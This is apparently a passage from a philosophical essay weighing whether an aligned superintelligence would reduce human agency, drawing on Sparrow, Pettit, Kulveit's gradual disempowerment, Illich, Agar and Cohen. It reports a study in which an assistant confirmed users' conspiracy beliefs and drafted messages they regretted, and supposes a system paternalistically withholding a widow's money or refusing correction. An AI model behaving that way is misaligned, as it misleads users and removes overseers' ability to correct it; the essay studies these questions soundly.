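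The humanist can answer that cures would give people more control over their own lives, while handing decisions to a superintelligence would take away their control over the common future. Someone cured of dementia would have her own life back, but in a world whose direction people no longer set. Most people, however, have very little control over the common future now. In a country with 50 million voters, each has one fifty-millionth of the say in a national election. A dying man might readily give up that share for another thirty years of life.

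This is a serious problem for anyone who measures agency person by person. The humanist's best response is that people also value belonging to a group that governs itself. A choir member who can't be heard may still care a great deal whether the choir is singing or a recording is playing. Many people feel this way about their countries, and some have risked their lives for national independence without expecting much personal influence afterwards. It doesn't follow that this feeling outweighs thirty years of someone else's life, and a humanist who thinks it does should be willing to tell the patient so.

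Another objection is that if agency is so important, we should enhance people instead of forbidding machines. Yudkowsky's hope that people will grow into Minds is a version of this. The humanist can accept it and still oppose superintelligent machines, since a government could ban them and fund human enhancement at the same time. On this view, people could eventually make decisions that no one today could understand, and the decisions would still be theirs.

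But enhancement has a version of the same problem. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that among six billion people, at least one will want to become a Mind immediately, and that she could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. Preventing this would require stopping people from getting much cleverer much faster than their neighbours. The commenter found it odd to restrict one person's intelligence because other people are not ready for anyone that clever. I agree, but it is no odder than forbidding a superintelligence for the same reason. A humanist who would let the woman go ahead but ban an aligned machine with the same powers cares about something besides agency, because everyone else would have the same amount of agency either way.

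## Would people have less agency beside a superintelligence?

An aligned superintelligence might never take a decision away from anyone. People could go on electing governments, choosing careers and arguing about flood walls as they do now, while it helped in the background. A humanist who opposes superintelligence to protect people's agency therefore has to show that it would reduce their agency even if it behaved perfectly. Robert Sparrow defends this claim, the second premise of the humanist argument, in *Friendly AI will still be our master*.

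### Why would a kind master still be a master?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers gained control, people would survive "at their sufferance" and, with luck, might become their pets. Many researchers have since asked how to make such machines friendly. Sparrow replies that people would still be like pets even if the machines treated them kindly.

Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. Pettit thinks a person is free only if nobody *could* stop her at will from doing what she wants. On a common view, she is free as long as nobody does stop her. In Pettit's terms, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering agent to respect the other's interests as the other sees them.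 *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024), a reply to Sparrow, illustrates this with a horse whose rider leaves the reins loose. The horse goes where it likes, but only while the rider allows it.

Interference does not always involve domination. A democratic government taxes people, but citizens can challenge the tax law in public and vote out the ministers who passed it.

Sparrow's argument has five steps:

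1. People are free only if no agent can interfere in their choices at will.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices and defeat any attempt to stop it.
3. Good intentions would make it less likely to interfere but would not remove its power to do so.
4. So people living beside a friendly superintelligence would not be free.
5. The loss of freedom is a strong reason not to build one.

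A benevolent dictator illustrates the third step. He might interfere in his subjects' lives only when it does them good, and they might be healthier and richer than people in neighbouring countries. But if they came to disagree with him about what was good for them, they could do nothing about it.

Sparrow also considers a more modest machine, which asks people what they want, listens to their discussions and carries out their decisions. He accepts that AI can be a useful tool in this way, but doesn't think listening is enough. Citizens are free under a government only if they can check its power when it fails to convince them and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that it could outwit anyone who tried to limit its power, so people would not have that last resort.

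Sparrow also draws on Pettit's "eyeball test", which holds that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects people to flatter a superintelligence, as dogs work to please their owners, and perhaps to live in fear that their luck will run out. This argument is weaker than the rest of his case, because if the system is reliably aligned, the fear is unfounded and the flattery is pointless.

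### Is domination a loss of agency?

Suppose the residents of the flooded town choose a wall, understand what it will cost, hear the objectors and get the wall they voted for. A superintelligence could have overruled them but didn't. They have exercised human-scale agency, and they would have it again at the next flood if the system still held back. So Sparrow's argument supports only the half of the second premise that says people would keep their decisions because the system let them, not the half that says decisions would pass to the machine.

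His third step may also prove too much. In many democracies the army could seize power next week, and it doesn't partly because the soldiers don't want to. If the mere ability to interfere amounted to domination, few countries with an army would be free. Sparrow could answer that a coup requires many soldiers to agree, and that they depend on civilians for food, fuel and pay. That is a good answer, but it makes domination a matter of degree, which Pettit accepts. The degree to which a superintelligence dominated people would then depend partly on how much it needed them.

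Defining alignment by what people want on reflection causes a different problem, because this may differ from what they say they want. Suppose a widow tells an aligned system to send her savings to a man she has met online, and it holds the money back because, on reflection, she would not want to send it. Pettit regards this sort of paternalism as a clear case of domination, since somebody else's view of her interests has replaced her own. If she wanted, on reflection, to make her own mistakes, the system would send the money, but it would still be the one working out what she wanted.

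### Could people stay in control of it?

A superintelligence that people could always correct or switch off would not dominate them, because it could interfere only as long as they let it. Researchers call a system that stays open to correction "corrigible". A comment in the online discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* claims that corrigibility would also solve gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

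But humanity cannot hold a switch collectively, so some people have to hold it for everyone else. A government with sole control of an obedient superintelligence could interfere in its citizens' lives more easily than any dictator has, because it would not need the cooperation of soldiers or officials. Even if the controllers had excellent intentions, everyone else would still depend on their goodwill, as a slave depends on a kind master's.

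A democracy with a superintelligence might be no less free than a democracy with an army, but only if citizens could remove the controllers and the controllers could correct the system. If the system accepts correction only because it is willing to, it could refuse if it became unwilling, and Sparrow's third step would apply again. The controllers would need a way to control it that did not depend on its willingness, such as cutting off a power supply it could not protect, and this would be difficult to arrange with something much cleverer than they are.

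### Could people bind it in advance?

Before anyone built the system, people could perhaps vote that it must never overrule an elected parliament, and engineers could make it incapable of wanting to. Sparrow says that preserving freedom would require something like this, but he has three doubts. A machine that cannot have certain desires may not be a real agent, or really intelligent. Engineers probably couldn't impose such limits on a superintelligence. And if they fixed its idea of people's interests, that idea might come to differ from people's actual interests.

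Luck answers the first doubt by pointing out that most people cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. The humanist also has little reason to care whether a machine that designs medicines and leaves parliaments alone counts as "genuinely" intelligent. The second doubt is whether engineers could build such a machine, but an objector who assumes alignment has already assumed that they can do something almost as hard.

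Sparrow's third doubt is more serious. People voting in 2040 cannot foresee life in 2140, and those alive in 2140 would live under limits they had not chosen. The founders could include a procedure for amending the limits, as most constitutions do, but later generations would then need enough control over the machine to make it accept an amendment. Without such a procedure, the best limits would restrain the machine rather than give it a goal. For example, later generations could govern as they liked under an order never to overrule a parliament, but not under an order to promote happiness as people understood it in 2040.

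### Could it give people more to decide?

A superintelligence could also let each person do more while leaving the choices to her. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer could find out whether her eviction was legal and write her own appeal. If the system only gave advice and carried out requests, it is hard at first to see what anyone would lose.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how a person could lose power to a system that only sends her messages. It defines disempowerment as D = A − B, where A is what she could have achieved with no adviser and B is what she can expect to achieve as she responds to the advice, both judged by the goals she had at the start. The model also includes how much she could still secure through her own choices if she ignored the messages. Under its assumptions, this amount falls as the adviser's influence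 grows, even though her goals stay the same.

The two quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose a shopkeeper who has moved abroad could have reached 50 points of her goals by learning the language. With a translation earpiece she can expect 80, so D is −30 and she has gained. But she never learns the language, and without the earpiece she could now reach only 20. She has more options than before as long as the earpiece works and translates faithfully, so whether she has more agency depends on how secure that condition is. An aligned system would meet it reliably, so the reply that superintelligence would widen people's options is strong for everyday life. It is weaker for politics, because citizens who understood a law only through the system's explanations would also need the system to find out that an explanation was wrong.

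### What if nobody could check or correct it?

If people lost the ability to correct the system, the reply from control would fail. The reply from chosen limits could survive, since a limit that holds still protects people who cannot inspect it. But they would have to trust engineers who might be long dead, and they could not find or fix a mistake in the limits. People might also keep wider options than they have today, perhaps far wider, but only while the system kept providing them. They could have a great deal of agency in practice, but only limits that never failed would protect them from domination.

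Luck thinks this might be acceptable. He first points out that Sparrow's reasoning seems to apply to God. On the philosopher Richard Swinburne's account, God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a being could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow it or meet it as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. This is a problem only for people who want there to be a God, and some atheists are glad there isn't one, partly for this reason.

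Luck's other argument should interest everyone. He imagines two futures in which new technology makes humanity decadent and fearful, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one, a friendly superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, it can act against those interests and stops the attack. Luck prefers the second future, although the superintelligence dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally" free, meaning as free as possible while some agent can still interfere when interference is right. He is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be such an agent.

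The victims in his example are other beings, so it resembles the case for a police force more than the case for a guardian. Someone could accept a power that prevents massacres and still reject one that can overrule her choice of career. But the example shows that avoiding domination can be worse than accepting it. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets. His view therefore supports the humanist less than it first seems to, because her third premise requires that nothing could make up for the loss.

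### Losing influence without a rebellion

Sparrow assumes that a superintelligence would be too powerful to check. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence to much less powerful systems that never disobey anyone.

Institutions serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. A company that treats its staff badly may lose them to a rival, and a government that ignores its citizens risks strikes, lost taxes and soldiers who refuse orders. If AI does the work more cheaply, the company replaces its staff, partly because its competitors are doing the same, and the former staff then have no labour to withdraw. *Position*, Kulveit and colleagues' version of their argument for the ICML machine-learning conference, considers a state that raises most of its money by taxing AI profits instead of its citizens' labour. Such a state has little incentive to ensure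 that citizens are represented. AI could also give it unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against further losses of influence.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. But alignment here has a stricter meaning, which is doing what people in general want on reflection. A superintelligence aligned in this sense would presumably warn people that they were losing influence and help them keep it. The mechanism is therefore most dangerous in a world with many systems, each aligned with a company or a ministry.

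Even with an aligned superintelligence, nobody would need most people's work, so institutions would serve them out of good will or because of rules that the superintelligence upheld. People today don't depend on good will alone, because they have something to bargain with. Losing that bargaining power would bring them closer to the position of Sparrow's pets, or of the gorillas in Russell's example, even if their lives were comfortable.

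People can depend on something without being disempowered by it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A city depends on its water company but can fine it or take it over. But people could also keep formal authority after losing real influence. A parliament might go on voting for laws that none of its members could assess, long after people had lost the ability to draft alternatives.

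### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to form movements and counter-movements, and countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so the process might branch or reverse. He also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before it arrives, as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run on it.

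The campaigns to ban superintelligence suggest that he is right about opposition, but his criticism applies best to the early stages. Workers can strike while employers need them, and voters can punish a government while elections still decide who governs. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, these powers fade, so early resistance might work where later resistance would not. This is a mixed result for the humanist, because determined people might prevent the loss, but might do it by keeping control of powerful AI rather than by never building it.

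The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests dealing with the problems as they emerge, which depends on people still having the means to do so. It also guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, but the passage gives no calculation for this. The humanist's objection doesn't depend on a high probability, because she is asking what would be lost if everything else went well.

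Its other objection is to her central claim. It argues that humans are selfish, close-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could handle hard problems much better. Handing decisions to it might therefore be very good, and could even increase people's effective control of their situation. This is true if control means getting the results one wants, since a man who hires a good driver is more likely to arrive safely than if he drives himself. But if control means making the decisions, he has given some of it up, and he is content because he can tell the driver to stop. People who handed their common future to a system they could not correct would get better results, but they would not have the power to stop it.

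### Evidence from present AI use

Evidence about present AI systems can show whether people sometimes give up control to a system that cannot compel them, but it cannot settle what would happen beside a superintelligence, which would be far more capable and might have far better values.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this question described here. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment.

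On one account, a conversation is disempowering if it leads someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not authentically their own, or to actions that do not fit their values. In one example, a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower her by misleading her about whether the forest contains endangered species, pressing her to care less about the forest, or writing a public comment for her that misstates her position. Losing a skill is not disempowering in itself, so a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS is no less empowered.

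One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, since a transcript rarely shows a person's real values or what they did next. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as expressions of regret.

| Type of distortion | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
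|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varied by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, the assistant confirmed people's belief that they were victims of a conspiracy. In others, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

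Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of human ratings, but a difference of one level can separate "moderate" from "severe". The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who regretted following advice but never returned to say so. Most importantly for the humanist's question, it does not measure how often Claude gave people more control, although Sharma and colleagues expect that AI will often empower people greatly. In the study's results, a tenant who used Claude to win her appeal would not offset a man who used it to break up with his girlfriend. The study therefore cannot show whether AI has increased or reduced people's agency overall.

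A second sample, of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, suggests that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to the models alone, because different people may have begun sending ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

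The other research they review is not encouraging either. They describe an experiment in which flattering AI made people less willing to repair a quarrel, and two randomised trials of sustained AI use that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Well-being is different from agency, though, since someone can make her own decisions and still be miserable.

Users in the rated sample approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average. Approval was well below average where people showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false. This matters because developers use people's preferences to train their systems. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360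 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of such replies much.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the approval ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. If people still wanted to defer after reflection, an aligned superintelligence would take over some of their decisions because they wanted it to. A humanist could regret this, but preventing it would mean overruling people about how to run their own lives.

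## Must an objector show that the present level is best?

A humanist who can't prove that people would lose their agency beside a superintelligence may complain that her burden of proof is too heavy. She objects only to going all the way to superintelligence, and she never said that the world has exactly the right amount of intelligence today.

This is a fair complaint, and opponents of human enhancement can make it too. *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, a thesis written in reply to Bostrom and Ord, accepts that more intelligence could benefit the person who has it. It argues that the enhancements would probably go to the better-off, which would be a serious injustice to people who couldn't afford them. It can therefore object to raising intelligence without claiming that the present level is ideal. The humanist can't use this objection, because an aligned superintelligence would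 distribute its benefits the way people wanted on reflection. But she can give the same kind of answer if she has a reason to think that things go wrong somewhere above today's level.

### How much does the size of the step matter?

Bostrom and Ord concede in their footnote 23 that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. They are discussing adults enhanced so much that they might become different people, but the point applies to any parameter, since a longer step is more likely to pass over a local optimum.

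A larger step in intelligence is more likely to contain a local optimum. Suppose four local optima are placed at random along a scale of intelligence. A step that covers a fraction f of the scale misses all four with probability (1 − f)⁴, so it contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)⁴.

| Size of the step | Chance that it contains a local optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.4% |
| 10 points | 4% |
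| 100 points | 34% |
| 300 points | 76% |
| 500 points | 94% |

Someone who claims that a one-point step passes over a peak has about a 1 in 250 chance of being right, but the same claim about a 300-point step is probably true. The exact figures mean little, since nobody knows how many peaks there are or whether they are scattered at random. If there were only one peak, a 300-point step would have only a 30% chance of passing over it.

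But a change can go past the best level and still leave people better off than they were. Suppose human life now scores 50 for how well it goes, would reach 90 with much better software under human direction, and would fall back to 70 with a superintelligence. The humanist could reasonably want to stop at 90, but she could not claim that nothing makes up for what people would lose, as her third premise requires, because 70 is better than 50. That claim requires life with a superintelligence to score below 50, and the figure of 76% is not evidence about whether it would.

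It wouldn't be very surprising if life were better at today's level of intelligence than at either a much lower level or superintelligence. If we had no idea how the goodness of life at one of these three levels was related to its goodness at the others, today's would have a one in three chance of being the best. The odds alone therefore give us little reason to suspect someone who rejects both a huge fall and a huge rise in intelligence.

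But past rises, from writing to computers, were mostly good for people, and a supporter of superintelligence can ask why the next ones should be different. So the humanist still needs to argue for a threshold beyond which further rises would do enough harm to leave people worse off than they are now.

### Did medicine pass a threshold?

The social critic Ivan Illich thought that many institutions had such a threshold. In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) argued that when an enterprise outgrows its natural scale, it first defeats its own purpose and then endangers society. He counted schools and hospitals as tools, along with machines.

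Illich's main example was medicine. He dated its first "watershed" to about 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of effective treatment from a medical graduate. After that, clean water saved babies and insulin prolonged the lives of diabetics. The second watershed came in the mid-1950s, when it became evident that medicine was creating new kinds of disease, such as infections by drug-resistant microbes. Doctors went on to spend heavily on prolonging the lives of the very sick, while families lost the ability to look after their own dying relatives. Illich told a similar story about transport. Steam trains let ordinary people travel as fast as a royal coach, but he claimed that society eventually spent more time on traffic than its vehicles saved.

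Parts of Illich's argument support the humanist. He thought that once an enterprise had gone too far, it no longer mattered who owned it, because "no form of management can make such fundamental destruction serve a social purpose". An aligned superintelligence is about as well managed as anything could be, so if he was right, alignment would not stop it from being destructive. He also remarked that prisoners in rich countries often have more goods and services than their families but no say in how these are made or used, which is close to what the humanist fears for everyone.

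Illich partly explains why there should be a threshold. A profession sets its own standards, meets them, and uses its success to justify expanding. Meanwhile, people stop doing things for themselves, so they need more of the service, and when the service causes trouble, the usual remedy is more of it. The point about standards would not apply to an aligned superintelligence, whose standard would be what people want on reflection, but the point about dependence might. If a system had settled everyone's quarrels for forty years, people might have become worse at settling them and need the system more.

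However, we can't tell from growing dependence when the harm exceeds the benefit. Illich says the marginal benefit of professional medicine fell and the marginal harm then rose. He also says society has no quantitative standards for adding up harms such as loneliness and social control. If so, nobody could check where the threshold was, and he asserts its position more than he explains it. He does allow that his argument doesn't depend on the exact years he gives.

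His medical example is also less convincing now. People in rich countries live years longer than they did in 1955, partly because of medicine. Illich could answer that a good part of the extra time is the prolonged sickness he was complaining about. But hardly anyone would choose to be treated by a doctor of 1955, let alone one of 1905. Even on his own account, crossing the second watershed means that *further* growth does harm, and people could still be far better off than they were before the first.

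Illich thought that several major institutions had crossed their second watershed within the previous decade, and he wanted to change them radically, so he was not defending the present either. He would pass the reversal test by asking for less. A humanist who agrees with him should either want less of some existing technology or explain why machine intelligence has not yet reached its second watershed.

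He wasn't against knowledge, either. He admired China's "barefoot doctors", lay health workers who took short courses and then gave their fellow workers vaccinations and first aid. Science, he wrote, can concentrate power or expand what each person can do. He wanted to limit the first use. A humanist can adopt this limit, but it is a threshold for how much people depend on tools they don't control, which need not correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

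### Agar's limit on enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar looks for the threshold in what humans can value. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, he accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels. His examples of radical enhancement include running a marathon in fifteen minutes and living for a thousand years, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

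Agar doesn't deny that radically cleverer people would find cures for cancer and heart disease, but he thinks many activities would lose the value they have in themselves. Suppose every chess player had a brain implant as powerful as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov. None of them would experience developing their talent over many years, as Kasparov did, and Agar thinks there would no longer be any point in playing.

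In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), Agar tells the philosopher John Danaher that we care about Jane Austen's fiction because of what we learn from it about human beings. A posthuman, someone enhanced far beyond the human range, might have no use for it. Agar sees "nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman", or about being a chimpanzee, but given what he values, he thinks it would be a mistake for him to become either. Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), calls this an anthropocentric ideal of enhancement and contrasts it with the objective ideal of transhumanists such as Ray Kurzweil.

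This is a real explanation, since if an activity's value depends on human capacities, that value should shrink as people's capacities move out of the human range. But it explains less about superintelligence, because people could live alongside a superintelligence without becoming posthuman. They could go on reading Austen, just as people kept learning chess after Kasparov lost to a computer.

One part of Agar's argument does apply to superintelligence. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan 2023) reports Agar's worry that radically enhanced scientists would reach conclusions that other scientists could accept only on authority. A physicist could be in the same position with a superintelligence. She might know that its theory was correct but never understand why, which could spoil much of what drew her to physics. But the same system might find a treatment for her daughter's leukaemia. Agar gives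 her a reason to regret the change, but no way to show that the regret should outweigh the treatment.

Agar has another argument that would produce a sharp threshold. Moral status seems to come in steps, with rocks at the bottom, then sentient animals, then persons, and he worries that radical cognitive enhancement would create a fourth. If we could save only one from a burning building, we would save a person before a cat, and by the same logic we might have to save a "post-person" before a person. The reviewer replies that beings with better moral judgment might treat us more kindly than we treat animals. That doesn't fully answer the fire example, because we would have the obligation however kind they were. But the argument applies to a superintelligence only if it has moral status of its own, and a system without experiences or interests presumably would have none.

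Agar also measures both kinds of enhancement from what is *currently* possible. The reviewer asks whether someone like Agar in the eighteenth century, if he could imagine today's computers, could have condemned them for taking human abilities so far beyond their limits. If so, the line between the two kinds moves with the present, as we would expect if it came from status quo bias.

Agar could reply that people can only judge by the values they have. His own illustration, the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, supports this reply. In the film, aliens take over people's minds, and the converts keep their memories but lose love and ambition. They think life has improved enormously and urge everyone else to join them. So the fact that we are glad of computers doesn't settle whether our ancestors would have been wrong to refuse them. But most of us can explain what computers have done for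 us, and our explanations don't sound like the converts' praise for their new lives.

In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies treats Agar's view as an example of evaluative conservatism, the view that we should have some preference for the values in our present way of life even if enhancement promises significant goods. If that is what supports the threshold, it rests mostly on attachment to what we have rather than on any effect of crossing it.

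### If every small step is good, where does one stop?

In footnote 24, Bostrom and Ord describe a series of poisonings and therapies that leaves intelligence far above today's level. This is awkward for anyone who believes in a threshold, because no single step looks like the one to refuse. Bostrom and Ord add that an opponent who worries about setting a precedent would have to show that deliberate enhancement is significantly more likely than therapy to lead to more enhancement, and that more enhancement would be bad.

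Brennan uses similar reasoning against Agar. One generation takes a moderate enhancement, and its new abilities become normal. The next generation takes another, which is moderate by the new standard. Eventually people are as far above us as radical enhancement would have put them, though nobody has been through a radical change.

Danaher had already asked Agar why the change couldn't be gradual. Agar answers that becoming demented is bad even if it happens slowly. That is true, but it doesn't address Brennan's claim that every stage of enhancement could be a gain, because every stage of dementia is a loss.

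The total change in G, the goodness of the consequences, between today and superintelligence is the sum of the changes at each step. If every step raises G, the end is better than the start, as the supporter claims. A humanist who thinks the end is worse must therefore accept that at least one step makes things worse.

The objector doesn't have to know which step does the harm. The harm may also come late. A town council might let software plan the buses, then the schools, then the budget, and save money every year, until something goes wrong and no councillor knows how to draw up a budget. At least one of those steps was worse than it looked. We also often set limits without knowing exactly where the harm begins. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour can be sensible even though nobody believes that driving suddenly becomes deadly at 71. But a limit set well short of the danger also rules out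 every safe step beyond it, and some of those steps might have cured diseases.

Brennan's proposal is also much more cautious than it sounds. Each enhancement has to be moderate compared with the recipient's existing abilities. Society would introduce about one set of enhancements per generation, with public debate each time and the option of stopping. He says a society should not go ahead if the only enhancement available is a radical one. To use his argument, a supporter of superintelligence would have to show that AI will improve in steps this small, with time between them. Brennan himself thinks the fear of a runaway intelligence explosion is mostly better directed at AI than at enhanced people.

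Even very gradual progress in AI would differ from his story. In his story, each generation of enhanced people starts from a higher level, so the next step is always small for them. People who live beside improving machines stay roughly where they are, so the machines get further ahead of them with each step, even if each machine is only slightly better than the last.

### When does risk justify staying put?

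So far the humanist has claimed that superintelligence would be worse than today, but she could make a weaker claim. Bostrom and Ord describe a society that isn't at a local optimum but doesn't know which of two curves it is on. Raising a parameter slightly would make things better on one curve and worse on the other. When the possible loss is much bigger than the possible gain, leaving the parameter where it is may be prudent.

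Let p be the probability that the change turns out badly, L the loss if it does, and g the gain if it turns out well. The change is worth making, on average, if (1 − p) × g is greater than p × L. If the gain would be 10 and the loss 200, people should refuse the change once p exceeds about 5%, even if it would probably succeed. If the gain would also be 200, they should refuse only when p is above 50%.

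Bostrom and Ord deny that uncertainty alone is a reason to refuse enhancement, because things could turn out much better than expected as well as much worse. They also suspect that the bad outcomes are easier to picture vividly, and that this combines with loss aversion to produce a particularly strong status quo bias. Some people think we should be more averse to risk than the formula allows. Bostrom and Ord answer that these people must also count the threats that greater intelligence would remove, and that reducing overall risk might even be a strong reason to enhance ourselves as soon as possible.

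That last reply depends on people using their extra intelligence well. The reply is stronger for superintelligence, because we are assuming that it is aligned and so would use its intelligence well. It is hard to think of better protection against a pandemic than a superintelligence that reliably pursues our goals. A humanist who appeals to risk therefore has to identify a danger that such a system would not help prevent, and this mostly limits her to dangers that come from having the system at all.

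### Clarke's lighter burden

Clarke would require a critic to show only that a change is more likely to harm than to help, which is less than Bostrom and Ord require. The critic can agree that some other level of intelligence would be better and still doubt that an attempt to reach it would succeed. Clarke calls it backfiring when an attempted improvement fails and leaves things worse than before. For example, the owner of a dirty old painting might know that it would look better clean but leave it alone because amateur restorers usually do more damage than the dirt does.

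Clarke is right that a critic doesn't have to deny that improvement is possible. But his version may make her case too easy to establish, because it considers the probability of harm but not its size. Suppose a change has a 60% chance of losing 10 and a 40% chance of gaining 30. It will probably do harm, but on average it gains 6. A change with a 90% chance of gaining 5 and a 10% chance of losing 100 will probably help, but on average it loses 5.5. Someone who judges by consequences should accept the first change and refuse the second, unless she is unusually cautious. Bostrom and Ord's comparison of expected gains and losses gives the right answer in both cases.

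Clarke's other criticism is more damaging. He thinks the test is pointless where estimates of risk rest on rival intuitions. Suppose a critic says enhancement will probably backfire, a supporter says it probably won't, and neither has much evidence. The critic has met the challenge by her own standards, but the supporter doesn't believe her. Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to decide between conflicting intuitions, but the two sides now have conflicting intuitions about risk.

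Whether this is true of superintelligence depends on the risk. Engineers can test whether a system does what its makers want and study the cases in which it doesn't. Experts still disagree about whether anyone could align a superintelligence, but they have some evidence. The humanist sets that risk aside and asks what would become of people after several generations beside a well-meaning system that could out-think all of them. Nobody has tried living that way, and although Illich's hospitals and today's chatbots may offer hints, an honest supporter and an honest humanist could study both and keep their original hunches. So I think Clarke is mostly right in the case of the humanist objection.

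The reversal test is still useful when an objection rests on a hunch about risk, because the hunch can itself come from status quo bias. Suppose a humanist expects more machine intelligence to backfire. We can ask whether she would also expect it to backfire if people carefully gave up some of the software they use now. If she does, and can't say what would go wrong in either case, she may simply distrust change. If she expects trouble in only one direction, she can probably say what the trouble is, and then other people can look for early signs of it.

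### What could still backfire if the system is aligned?

Alignment rules out the most familiar ways for a project to backfire. The system would not misread its instructions or pursue its own aims. If one of its reforms turned out badly, it would tell people and help them undo it, assuming they would want this on reflection. Hardly any human project has had that advantage, and enhancement doesn't have it either, since a cleverer population could still make serious mistakes and refuse to admit them.

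People could still be wrong about what to want. They might think carefully, hand their government over to the system, and never regret it, because within sixty years nearly everyone alive would have grown up under the new arrangement. Whether that counts as backfiring depends on whose values we use. Nothing has gone wrong by the values of the people living then, but Agar would say that we should judge by our own, since we are the ones deciding.

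The system might also do damage merely by existing. A talented student might give up mathematics because a machine would already have a proof of anything she proved. The machine could withhold its proofs at her request, but she would still know that they existed. If millions of people were discouraged in this way, the harm would be serious, and worse if nobody could reverse it.

But the humanist was worried about these losses from the start, and the idea of backfiring doesn't give her a new reason to expect them. It does reduce what she has to prove, since she can now say that the losses would probably outweigh the benefits without claiming to know that they would.

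An objector who relies on a present estimate of risk should revise it as the evidence changes. If people spent a century beside systems somewhat more capable than themselves, and still governed their towns and took up mathematics, she should think the next step less likely to backfire. She therefore can't promise that the loss would remain however long humanity waited, which is the fourth premise of the humanist argument.

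## Can it be rational to keep what exists when something better is on offer?

Bostrom and Ord assume that someone who prefers the status quo needs a further reason for it, such as risk or transition costs. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something of greater value could replace them. He thought that anyone with something valuable to lose already has a reason to prefer the status quo. This view, conservatism about value, could help the humanist objector a good deal. She could admit that a world with an aligned superintelligence might be better than ours, and that nobody chose the present level of intelligence, and still have a reason to keep the world she has.

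### Cohen's college

Cohen was a Marxist, and his conservatism has little to do with conservative politics. One of his examples was All Souls, his college at Oxford. Suppose a reform would make the college better at promoting research but destroy its identity. Cohen thought this loss was a reason not to reform it. He didn't oppose all change, but he wanted the college to remain "what (but not therefore exactly *as*) it is". *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) points out that the college has installed plumbing and electricity without ceasing to be All Souls.

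Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing something for more than the amount of value in it. A thing has particular value when it is good in itself and we value it as the very thing it is. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose it were made of a unique material, and Michelangelo could have broken it up and used the material for an *Eve* that everyone agreed was better. Someone who cared only about the amount of beauty in the world would let him do it, but Cohen would object. A thing has personal value because of its place in somebody's life. A woman may keep her wedding dress for forty years because she got married in it, even if the dress was never especially good.

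In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains a version of Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) identifies a third strand, the idea that we should accept some things as given instead of shaping them. This is close to Sandel's objection to enhancement, and Cohen had enhancement in mind too. He imagined a man steadily replacing the defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and called the scene "ghastly". He also said he wouldn't want to remove all our bad features, such as envy, partly because they belong to the package that makes human beings the creatures we cherish.

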